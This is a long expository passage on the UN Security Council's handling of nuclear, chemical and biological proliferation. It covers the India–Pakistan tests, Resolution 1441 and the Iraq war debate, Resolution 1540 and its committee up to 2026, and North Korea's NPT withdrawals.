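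The declaration gained weight because the Council kept repeating it. The Council did so in 1998, after the nuclear tests in South Asia, and in 2004 in Resolution 1540, which it adopted under Chapter VII. It did so again in 2009 in Resolution 1887 (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A government can therefore no longer plausibly argue that weapons proliferation is outside the Council's remit. It can still argue that its own program is harmless, because the Council emphasized in the first numbered paragraph of Resolution 1887 that it would determine whether each situation of non-compliance was a threat to the peace.

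### India and Pakistan test nuclear weapons

India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. If proliferation in itself was a threat to the peace, these were the clearest cases yet. On June 6 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden had sponsored. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) contains the text and debate.

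In the preamble the Council reiterated the 1992 statement. It condemned the tests, demanded that both governments conduct no more, and called upon them to stop their weapons programs, stop making fissile material and refrain from deploying weapons. It encouraged other states to prevent exports that could help those programs. But it did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions, and it made no new determination about India or Pakistan. It recognized the tests as a "serious threat" to non-proliferation efforts, not as a threat to the peace. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, welcomed the absence of economic sanctions and called those that some countries had already imposed unjustified.

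Neither India nor Pakistan belonged to the NPT or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement to ban all nuclear explosions. Slovenia acknowledged that both could legitimately say they had broken no treaty. Fry argues that the Council filled this gap by imposing the test-ban treaty's core duty on both, and even on all other states, which it "calls upon" in the same paragraph not to test.

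The claim is plausible for the demand addressed to India and Pakistan, but overstated for the rest. The test-ban treaty had not entered into force even for the states that had ratified it. Mutalov reports that "calls upon" does not ordinarily create obligations, and that the United States regards only "decides" or an equivalent word as binding. Council members also disagreed about the resolution's meaning, with China describing it as making explicit demands and Costa Rica calling it a vigorous appeal.

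Both countries announced that they would stop testing, but they kept their weapons and stayed out of the two treaties. Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that includes all five permanent members, exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade.

Several governments complained during the 1998 debate that the Council was being selective. Gambia said it was untenable to have one set of rules for some states and another for others. The United Arab Emirates accused the Council of making an exception for Israel. Pakistan called the resolution an attempt by the five official nuclear powers to legitimize their arsenals, and denied that the Council had any competence over non-proliferation. Costa Rica, a sponsor of the resolution, admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier nuclear tests "for reasons of global balance".

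The Council kept Iraq under sanctions for more than twelve years, although Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, but only reprimanded India and Pakistan after they exploded several. Part of the difference is principled, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait and broken its NPT commitments. The rest is political. The permanent members had no common interest in punishing India, a country of nearly a billion people, and Article 39 does not oblige the Council to treat similar cases alike. The word "proliferation" also favors the permanent members, because it refers to the spread of weapons to new owners and not to existing arsenals.

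In *Weapons of Mass Destruction and the United Nations*, a report on a conference of diplomats and experts, Bajema and Samii (2004) called the Council "irresolute" in dealing with actual cases. They attributed this mostly to disagreement among the permanent members. They also noted that the Council had no criteria for judging how serious a proliferation threat was, and no firm legal basis for enforcing the nonproliferation norm on states outside the treaties.

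### Resolution 1441 and the road to war

By 2002 the United States wanted to settle the Iraqi question, by force if necessary. That September, the George W. Bush administration claimed in its National Security Strategy a right to act against emerging threats even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. It still took Iraq to the Council, which unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on November 8. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) contains the resolution's full text and a summary of the speeches.

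Acting under Chapter VII, the Council recognized that Iraq's non-compliance and proliferation of weapons threatened international peace. It decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, and gave the country "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to make a complete declaration of its programs. Inspectors could now enter any site, including presidential palaces. They could also interview scientists in private or abroad, and freeze all movement around a building while they searched it. False statements combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. After a report of non-compliance, the Council would meet "in order to consider the situation". It recalled its repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

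This wording was a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia feared that the original American and British draft set too low a threshold for military action and minimized the Council's role. Both camps voted for the final text but explained it differently. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", meaning no automatic resort to force. He also said that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop a state from defending itself or enforcing the Council's resolutions. Mexico's ambassador said that force required the Council's "prior, explicit authorization". Syria said it had voted yes only after receiving assurances that the resolution would not serve as a pretext for an attack.

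Inspectors returned on November 27. They made more than 700 inspections before leaving in March 2003, and supervised the destruction of about 70 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than 150 kilometers. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On March 7 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program, and Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain proposed a further resolution, failed to win enough support, and withdrew it on March 17. The invasion began three days later.

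### Did the old authority revive?

The British government relied on what lawyers call the revival argument, which Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, summarized for Parliament on March 17. The Council had authorized force in Resolution 678 to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area. He argued that the ceasefire in Resolution 687 only suspended that authority, because the ceasefire depended on Iraq's disarmament, and that a material breach would revive it. The Council had found such a breach in Resolution 1441 and offered Iraq one last chance, which he said Iraq had not taken.

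*Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, notes that people widely understood "serious consequences" to include armed force. "Material breach" is a term from treaty law, where a serious violation by one party can entitle the others to suspend the agreement.

This argument is stronger than its critics often allow. In the first paragraph of Resolution 687, the Council affirmed its thirteen earlier resolutions, including 678, "except as expressly changed below", and the rest of the text did not expressly cancel the authority to use force. When American, British and French aircraft struck Iraq in January 1993, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said that they had a mandate under Resolution 678. In Resolution 1441, the Council promised only to "consider" a report of non-compliance, which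 the United States and Britain took to require a discussion but not a decision.

The text of Resolution 687 gives good support to the reply that only the Council could decide that the ceasefire was over. Under paragraph 33, the ceasefire took effect when Iraq notified the UN of its acceptance, without waiting for Iraq to finish disarming. In paragraph 34, the Council decided that it would itself "take such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution. It mentioned "all necessary measures" only for the Iraq-Kuwait border, and even there it reserved the measures to itself. It would be strange if individual states had kept a broader power to enforce disarmament than the Council had spelled out for defending Kuwait.

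The debate on Resolution 1441 supports the same conclusion. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said that after a further breach the matter would return to the Council for discussion, and that he expected the Council then "to meet its responsibilities". Most members described a two-stage process, with the Council in charge of the second stage. Several British lawyers thought another resolution was necessary, although the sponsors' search for one in March 2003 does not prove that the sponsors thought so too. Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's chief lawyer, had advised in January that an attack without a further Council decision would be unlawful. Goldsmith advised confidentially on March 7 that a new resolution would be the safest legal course, although he thought a reasonable case existed without one.

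The reply to the revival argument is the better reading. Under the revival argument, any coalition member that judged Iraq's conduct bad enough could still rely, twelve years later, on a permission given in 1990 for a war over Kuwait, even while most of the Council wanted inspections to continue.

Both sides of the debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq argued about what the Council had authorized. Britain did not claim self-defense, and the United States mentioned it but also relied on earlier Council resolutions. The invasion is therefore poor evidence that states accept a right of preventive self-defense, even though the Bush administration had just announced one.

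### What investigators found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. In autumn 2004 its head, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons program by about 1996. The team found no stockpiles, only scattered old munitions. American troops later found several thousand more, nearly all decayed leftovers from before 1991.

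Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that Iraq had been working on missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Inspections and sanctions had therefore restrained a government that still had weapons ambitions. Nobody can say how long they would have kept working, particularly as support for the sanctions had been weakening for years.

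Before 1991, outsiders missed most of Iraq's large nuclear program. In 2003, several governments made the opposite mistake and were confident that Iraq had weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The inspectors on the ground were closer to the truth that year than the governments that went to war.

### The High-level Panel's answer

In September 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that the UN faced a decisive moment, and announced a panel to consider how the UN should deal with new threats. Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, chaired the panel, whose sixteen members included former senior officials from all five permanent members' governments. Its report, *A more secure world*, appeared on December 2, 2004.

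The panel accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack if nothing else will stop it and the response is proportionate. It found the question harder when the danger was real but distant, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons. The panel opposed states acting alone against such dangers. It said that states with good arguments and evidence for preventive military action should put them to the Council, which can authorize force if it chooses. The panel wanted no change to Article 51 and read Chapter VII as broad enough to cover distant threats as well as present ones. UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN* reported that the panel thought the Council might have to act earlier and more decisively where terrorists and weapons of mass destruction were involved.

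The panel gave two main reasons. First, if a threat is not imminent, there is by definition time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to return to the military option later. Second, a right of preventive war could not belong to one country only: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Ireland had made much the same point about Osirak in 1981.

The main objection is that the time to act safely may run out before the threat becomes imminent. A state building a bomb may be years from using it but only months from having it, and attacking that state once it is armed could start a nuclear war. A government that feels threatened would then have to act before the law allows it in order to act safely. The Council may also do nothing during those months, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally, and the Council's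 treatment of India and Pakistan suggests that its response can be mild even without a veto.

The panel's proposal does not remove this danger, but rests on the judgment that the opposite danger, of states starting wars on bad evidence, is greater. The Iraq case supports that judgment fairly well. The governments that would not wait for the Council were wrong about the weapons, and waiting the months Blix had asked for would have done far less harm than the war. But one case cannot show that waiting is always safer, and the judgment would be harder to defend if a state had expelled its inspectors.

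An objection from the other side is that the panel gave the Council too much freedom to authorize preventive war. The panel tried to meet this objection by proposing five tests for any use of force: the seriousness of the threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportionate means, and a reasonable chance that action would do less harm than inaction. At the World Summit of September 2005, governments declined to adopt the tests and declared instead that the Charter's existing provisions were sufficient to deal with the full range of threats to peace.

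## Resolution 1540 and rules for every state, 2004 to 2026

On April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which ordered every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, smugglers and other non-State actors. The Council's earlier orders on South African and Iraqi weapons had each targeted one government. Resolution 1540 accused no government of wrongdoing and set no end date for these duties.

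### The gap in the treaties

The main weapons treaties are agreements between states about what states may own. A terrorist group cannot join the NPT and does not break it by building a nuclear bomb. The treaties apply to private people only through the national laws of countries that have joined.

The size of the gap this left is debatable. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already obliged its members to make its prohibitions criminal offenses at home, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliged its members to prevent biological weapons on their territory. The NPT has no similar clause on private conduct. In the afternoon session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), a public debate six days before the vote, Argentina said that the terrorist danger did not necessarily mean there was "a vacuum or a lacuna" in the existing agreements. Most speakers who addressed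 the point disagreed, including several who disliked the resolution.

The black market run by Abdul Qadeer Khan was the best evidence for the majority view. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 a German shipping company, at its government's request, diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. A Malaysian factory had made many of the parts. It said it had not known their purpose, and the Malaysian police cleared it. Malaysia had no general law controlling exports of such goods until 2010.

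The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* gives the Khan revelations and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as the two motives for the resolution. Khan was a private supplier to governments, while al-Qaida was a possible customer. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* likewise describes non-State actors as both suppliers and recipients. Export controls and customs checks are the obvious remedy for a supplier like Khan, but secure materials and laws that allow police to arrest people before they obtain a weapon matter more against a group that wants one.

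Some speakers thought the danger lay almost entirely in government arsenals. Mexico told the UN Security Council that only governments had so far been able to produce weapons of mass destruction, so a terrorist group could get them only from an official stockpile. That was wrong about chemical weapons, because the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had made its own sarin, the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

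### The counter-terrorism model

The Council had issued this kind of order once before, in Resolution 1373 of September 28, 2001, which required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The Council took much of this from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force and that most governments had not ratified, so it bound states to rules they had not accepted by treaty. The resolution also set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee to receive reports from states.

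Marschik (2005) explains in *The Security Council as World Legislator* why this was new. During the 1990s the Council had set up criminal tribunals, drawn borders, run territories and decided questions of compensation, but always to restore peace after a particular conflict. In Resolution 1373 it created "general and abstract" duties, which is how lawyers usually describe legislation.

Even so, the Council had been responding to the attacks of September 11, which it had already called a threat to the peace. In April 2004, no terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon. The Council could have cited Khan's sales, but the resolution did not mention him.

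### From the American draft to the vote

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003, asking the Council to require states to criminalize proliferation. Starting in December, an American draft circulated among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the project narrowed over those months from a plan mainly for active measures against proliferators to a code of conduct that all five could accept.

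The elected members received the draft in late March 2004. The sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, on April 6. Brazil circulated an alternative approach two days later and amendments on April 20. Brazil wanted the Council to replace the word "non-proliferation" with language about denying non-State actors access to weapons, which would have avoided old disputes about who may have nuclear weapons. At the morning session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Brazil's ambassador, Ronaldo Sardenberg, said that the sponsors had not been very responsive and had accepted only a few of the proposals.

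Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had asked for that public debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members wanted to speak, and the president limited each to four minutes. The Philippines, an elected Council member, spoke first. Its delegate argued that "those who are bound should be heard", noting that his country had no such weapons to proliferate but would have the same duties as countries that had them.

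In the debate, Non-Aligned countries wanted the Council to define its terms, give the new committee a fixed life and a clear mandate, and mention disarmament. The final text includes definitions, limits the committee to two years and mentions disarmament in the preamble, but no operative paragraph orders any state to disarm. Brazil, Algeria, Jordan and the Non-Aligned Movement also thought the Council did not need to invoke Chapter VII, since Article 25 already requires members to carry out its decisions, but the sponsors kept the reference.

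The Council had a sound legal reason to adopt Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. Article 2(7) lets the UN intervene in a state's domestic affairs only through enforcement measures under that chapter, and a country's criminal code is plainly a domestic matter. It is doubtful whether a duty to legislate counts as an "enforcement measure", but states could have resisted a resolution outside Chapter VII much more easily.

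### The finding and the definitions

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) opens with the Council "affirming" that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of their means of delivery, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The Council was repeating its 1992 declaration, and "affirming" is softer than the usual "determining". But this time the statement is in a resolution and comes before the words "Acting under Chapter VII", so the Council evidently meant it as an Article 39 determination. Later in the preamble, the Council added that illicit trafficking in these weapons and related materials "also poses a threat".

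Both findings in 2004 defined the threat as a type of activity, wherever it might occur, and named no state, place or event. The Council mentioned groups on its terrorism sanctions list, but only as examples of who might seek such weapons. In 1977 it had tied the threat to the policies of the South African government, and in 1991 Iraq had just been expelled from Kuwait. A finding about a civil war loses its basis when the war ends, but proliferation in general has no clear end point.

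The finding in Resolution 1540 is also much broader than the orders that follow it. It covers proliferation by governments, but the Council did not tell any government to give up a weapon. Nigeria complained in the debate that the sponsors had made non-proliferation the goal instead of disarmament.

A footnote to Resolution 1540 defines three terms "for the purpose of this resolution only". It defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The test is authority, so a private company that makes missile parts under a government contract is outside the definition, and a government scientist who sells secrets without authorization is within it. A government therefore has some control over which category its own people fall into. Pakistan's government said that Khan had acted alone, which made him a non-State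 actor. If it had admitted to authorizing the sales, he might have been a state agent, and most of Resolution 1540 would not have applied to him.

The Council defined "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", which excludes piloted aircraft. "Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could be used for these weapons and that appear in relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists. The Council attached no list of its own, so a government that has joined few treaties and drawn up no list must work out for itself which pumps, chemicals and machine tools it has to control.

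### The orders

In paragraph 1, the Council decided that all states must refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to make, acquire, move or use these weapons. This is the simplest duty, and governments can comply without taking any action.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The Council mentioned terrorist purposes "in particular", so the laws must also apply to smugglers who act only for money. Commentators usually call this a duty to pass criminal laws. The paragraph does not use the word "criminal", but it would be hard to prohibit such conduct effectively in any other way. Brazil had wanted the Council to respect the independence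 of national parliaments. The phrase "in accordance with their national procedures" lets each parliament choose how to legislate, but it still has to pass the laws.

Paragraph 3 imposes the most demanding obligations. States must account for and secure sensitive items in production, use, storage and transport, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit and re-export, including the financing of such trade. They must also check who the final user of an exported item will be and set "criminal or civil penalties" for breaches. The paragraph, which is the part of the resolution that addresses the Khan affair, covers proliferation to governments as well as to non-State actors. A state must therefore control a centrifuge part bound for another government's secret program just as it would one bound for a terrorist cell.

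Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to report, for up to two years, on how states were carrying out the resolution. The Council only "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months, so a state could argue that it has no legal duty to report.

In paragraph 5 the Council decided that the resolution should not be read as changing the rights and duties of states under the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the chemical treaty. Governments that feared the Council would rewrite the NPT had made this provision a condition of their support. The Council could have changed treaty rights, as it had in 1991 when it overrode the NPT by suspending Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

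In the remaining, less demanding paragraphs, the Council invited richer states to help those that lacked laws, experience or money, and called on all states to draw up control lists, inform industry and cooperate against trafficking.

### Interdiction and force

Interdiction, or stopping and searching ships or aircraft suspected of carrying weapons, was the most sensitive subject in the drafting. On the high seas, a warship needs the consent of the state whose flag a vessel flies before boarding it, with a few exceptions such as piracy. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because it found no legal ground to seize the cargo. The following year the United States and ten partners founded the Proliferation Security Initiative to cooperate in stopping such shipments. A Council resolution endorsing interdiction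 could have given these governments the authority they had lacked.

China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the UN Security Council that "a reference to interdiction was deleted at the request of the Chinese delegation" from the draft resolution. In paragraph 10, the Council calls on states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, in line with their own laws and "consistent with international law". Norway praised the Proliferation Security Initiative in the debate, and American officials later cited paragraph 10 in its support. The paragraph supports voluntary cooperation but gives navies no new right to board foreign ships.

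Other governments worried that Chapter VII would become an excuse for attacking states that failed to pass the required laws. Nigeria thought citing the chapter signaled a readiness to take enforcement action against those states. Nepal suspected the Council wanted "to keep the option open" of imposing its will on members. The Philippines said it accepted "as articles of faith" the sponsors' assurances, including that the draft did not by itself authorize enforcement against a state that could not or would not comply. The British delegate confirmed in the debate that any enforcement would require a new Council decision.

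Pakistan had the most at stake because it was home to the Khan network and was a nuclear power outside the NPT. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Security Council at the adoption meeting that the draft had emerged from "restricted consultations" among the permanent members. The draft had raised concerns about the system as a whole and about Pakistan's position as a nuclear-armed state. Akram nevertheless credited the sponsors with serious efforts to address these concerns, and Pakistan voted in favor.

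The text supports the sponsors' assurances. It contains no equivalent of the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council used to authorize force against Iraq in 1990. The preamble mentions the need to combat terrorist threats "by all means", but only "in accordance with the Charter", and preambles do not authorize action. In paragraph 11 the Council reserved "further decisions" to itself. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) reached the same conclusion a few months after the vote, and added that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive governments could get states to implement it. Governments had good reason to want all this on the record after the dispute over whether earlier resolutions authorized the 2003 war.

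### May the Council make general law?

Many speakers who supported the aim of Resolution 1540 thought the Security Council was the wrong body to pursue it. Nepal urged the Council to resist acting as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one". Egypt said that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority and that a body built to deal with immediate crises is badly suited to designing permanent arrangements. Mexico was troubled by the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda". India warned of a shift in power from the General Assembly to the Council, and Pakistan said when it voted that the Council could not legislate for the world.

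Joyner (2007), in *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System*, turned this unease into a legal argument. The Charter already provides for general arms rules. Article 26 tells the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the members, and Article 11(1) allows the General Assembly to consider the principles of disarmament. In Joyner's view, the Council confused this limited and long-unused role with its power to enforce the peace under Chapter VII, and so took over a job it was supposed to share with the member states.

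Joyner's reading of the Charter is a serious one, because Article 26 shows how the drafters expected general rules on weapons to be made, with the Council proposing them and governments agreeing to them. But Article 26 is about the armaments of states, and most of Resolution 1540 is about non-state actors. The argument applies better to paragraph 3, which also covers trade between governments. The Charter also doesn't make Article 26 the Council's only way to deal with weapons. If it did, the 1977 embargo on South Africa and the disarmament of Iraq would need explaining, although Joyner could answer that each had a particular target.

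The defenders start from Article 39, which covers "any threat to the peace", and Article 41, whose list of measures is open-ended. They argue that if a threat can come from anywhere, a measure that binds only some states will fail because smugglers will move to the others. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed Resolution 1373 as a quicker way to make urgently needed law ("The Security Council Starts Legislating", 2002, cited in SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*). In *The Security Council as World Legislature*, Talmon (2005) recognized that such claims were revolutionary, since lawyers had long agreed that no international legislature exists. He still accepted that the Council may legislate, provided that a general rule is necessary for peace and proportionate to the threat, and he thought it should reflect what the wider membership wants.

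Several governments took a similar middle position. South Korea called treaties the normal and most appropriate way to create new duties but thought the danger was too urgent to wait for one. It wanted the Council to use its legislative authority only "with caution, and in exceptional circumstances". Jordan would have preferred a negotiated agreement but accepted "a measured intervention". Algeria said that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate but supported action because no binding standards existed.

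Some evidence supports the argument from urgency. Governments had been negotiating a treaty on nuclear terrorism since 1998, but the General Assembly adopted it only in April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540. The treaty covers nuclear and radioactive material but not germs or nerve gas, and it binds only the states that join. Waiting for treaties would have left the kind of gap that Khan's suppliers had used.

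But urgency justifies a temporary rule better than a permanent one. Egypt wanted the Council's rules to last only until governments had ratified an agreement to replace them. Nigeria and the Non-Aligned Movement also asked for a negotiated agreement to follow. No such agreement has replaced Resolution 1540, and the Council set no end date for the duties themselves.

The resolution's permanence also strengthens the objection about consent. A government can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, but it cannot leave Resolution 1540 without leaving the UN, and any permanent member can keep the resolution in force by vetoing its repeal. Defenders can reply that every member accepted the Council's powers when it joined, but few members can have expected those powers to include drafting export laws.

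On balance, the defenders of Resolution 1540 have the better case that it was lawful. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a particular actor or place, and the Council did not change existing treaties. Governments have also accepted the resolution. Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan all voted for it despite their doubts, nearly every state has since reported to the committee, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate each time it was due to expire. But in 2004 hardly anyone defended a private right to own nerve gas, and the Council was spreading a rule that almost all governments already favored. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the Council tried to legislate on a question that divided them.

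The Council has not legislated often. Hou (2023) sorts its legislative resolutions into only three groups, on counter-terrorism, non-proliferation and the smuggling of migrants.

### Reports and laws

The committee was meant to last two years but is still at work. The Council extended it in 2006 and 2008, and then for ten years in 2011. On November 30, 2022, in Resolution 2663, the Council extended it again until the end of November 2032.

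Reporting started slowly. By April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline, 129 of the UN's 191 members had sent a first report. By March 2026, 185 of 193 had done so, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), and 157 states had named an official as a contact point for the resolution. These figures are high for a UN reporting system, but they measure paperwork, and a first report may describe only what a government intends to do.

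States have been slower to pass export-control laws than to submit reports. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export-control legislation. Nearly half the governments in one of the world's main manufacturing regions therefore still lacked a basic part of what the Council had ordered 22 years earlier. The newsletter reasonably describes the figure as considerable progress. In 2004 the Philippine delegate had hoped that, with the support of the wider membership, "the law on the books will be the law on the ground". The Philippines passed its own law on strategic trade in 2015.

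Shortages of money and staff explain part of the delay. Training customs officers to recognize a centrifuge part costs more than writing an export law. Many countries also make few sensitive goods and have more pressing problems. Egypt predicted this in 2004, when it warned against using Chapter VII for failures beyond a government's control. The committee has therefore worked mainly by helping states. It took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, and in April 2026 more than forty officials from nearly twenty Costa Rican ministries and institutions met to work on a national plan, with German funding. Private companies also do some of the work. The logistics group DHL told the UN's experts in March 2026 that it screens all shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists.

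The committee cannot punish anyone, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for failing to pass the required laws. This is weak enforcement for a Chapter VII resolution, but threats might not have achieved more. Most states that lag behind are poor or indifferent, and a government that passes a law under threat may still not enforce it.

A harder limit is that Resolution 1540 works only through governments. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Islamic State group had used mustard agent in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, when it ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq. Syrian and Iraqi laws could not have stopped the group in the territory it ruled. Nobody has shown how many other attempts the new laws prevented, and prevented attempts would leave little trace.

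### The committee in 2025 and 2026

The 1540 Committee's members have recently had trouble agreeing among themselves. In August 2025 its chair, Panama's ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba, told the Council that the committee was still trying to agree on its program of work for the period to January 2026. According to the UN, he reported seven official and two unofficial meetings since March 2024 and called full implementation "a long-term task". The committee gave the Council much the same assessment in November.

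The underlying dispute is about the committee's experts, who analyze national reports and advise governments. Their proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. According to Security Council Report, Russia insists that the committee strictly direct the experts, while the United States wants less oversight. In November 2025 Russia complained of attempts to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate. The United States replied that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

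When the Council held its annual briefing on March 16, 2026, the 1540 Committee had no chair, because members had not agreed on how to divide such posts for the year. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, gave the briefing instead. Only six of the nine expert positions were filled. According to UNODA, all Council members still called the resolution a central pillar of non-proliferation. The committee had nonetheless published its first technical guide to export controls, which is voluntary, and adopted a program running to January 2027.

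The committee's next large task is a comprehensive review of how states have carried out the resolution, due by December 2027. It agreed on the procedure in December 2025 and asked governments to update their information by the end of May 2026. Officials are also asking whether the old controls are adequate for newer goods. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Philippine officials and companies discussed semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, fields in which sensitive items may cross borders as electronic files rather than physical goods. Paragraph 3 of the resolution can already apply to some of that trade because the Council's definition of "related materials" includes technology, but only technology that is covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national list, and that could be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its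 means of delivery.

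## North Korea, 1993 to 2017

North Korea joined the NPT, came under suspicion of cheating, announced its withdrawal, and then tested nuclear weapons while maintaining that the treaty no longer applied to it. Neither South Africa nor Iraq had tried this. The Security Council responded with a mild request in 1993 and first imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in 2006.

### Leaving the treaty twice

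North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992, although the treaty requires members to do so within eighteen months. IAEA inspectors soon found that its nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared. They asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused, saying these were ordinary military facilities. On March 12, 1993, it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

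Article X of the NPT allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and the "unjust" demands of the IAEA's governing board. Mutalov rejects both reasons, arguing that the exercises were unrelated to the treaty's subject, particularly since the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also argues that North Korea should have taken its complaint about the IAEA to the IAEA.

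The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council on April 1, 1993. On May 11 the Council adopted Resolution 825, with thirteen votes in favor and China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993). The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and honor its obligations. It did not determine that there was a threat to the peace, cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions.

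The Council also did not rule on whether North Korea's reasons were good enough, although Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had questioned them. Fry cites a suggestion that some permanent members did not want to set a precedent that could be used against them if they left a treaty themselves. In 2001, the United States used a very similar clause to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses.

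North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, 1993, one day before the notice expired. A year later, with a draft sanctions resolution before the Council, it entered the talks with the United States that produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Under the deal, it froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons material. Security Council Report credits the prospect of sanctions with helping diplomacy both times. That is plausible, but former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June 1994 and American preparations for a possible war also pushed both sides toward a deal.

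IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until late 2002. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second way of making bomb material. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect immediately, saying it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

Most lawyers rejected that calculation, though Fry thinks it has some merit, since North Korea had only suspended its earlier notice. The IAEA reported the matter to the Council in February. Council members expressed concern and said they would follow developments, which left room for what became the six-party talks between China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in those talks to abandon its nuclear programs and return to the NPT, but the parties soon disagreed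 about how to carry out the agreement.

### From missiles to a nuclear test

North Korea fired seven ballistic missiles on July 4, 2006 (July 5 in Korea), and the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1695 on July 15. The resolution demanded that North Korea suspend its missile program and required all states to prevent transfers of goods, technology and money that could help its missile or weapons programs.

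China and Russia had insisted on leaving out Chapter VII. Mutalov says they feared the United States would treat a reference to it as permission to enforce the resolution on its own, by economic or military means. The Council instead cited its "special responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". In the preamble, the UN Security Council (2006) reaffirmed Resolution 1540's general statement that proliferation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", but it expressed only "grave concern" about the launches themselves.

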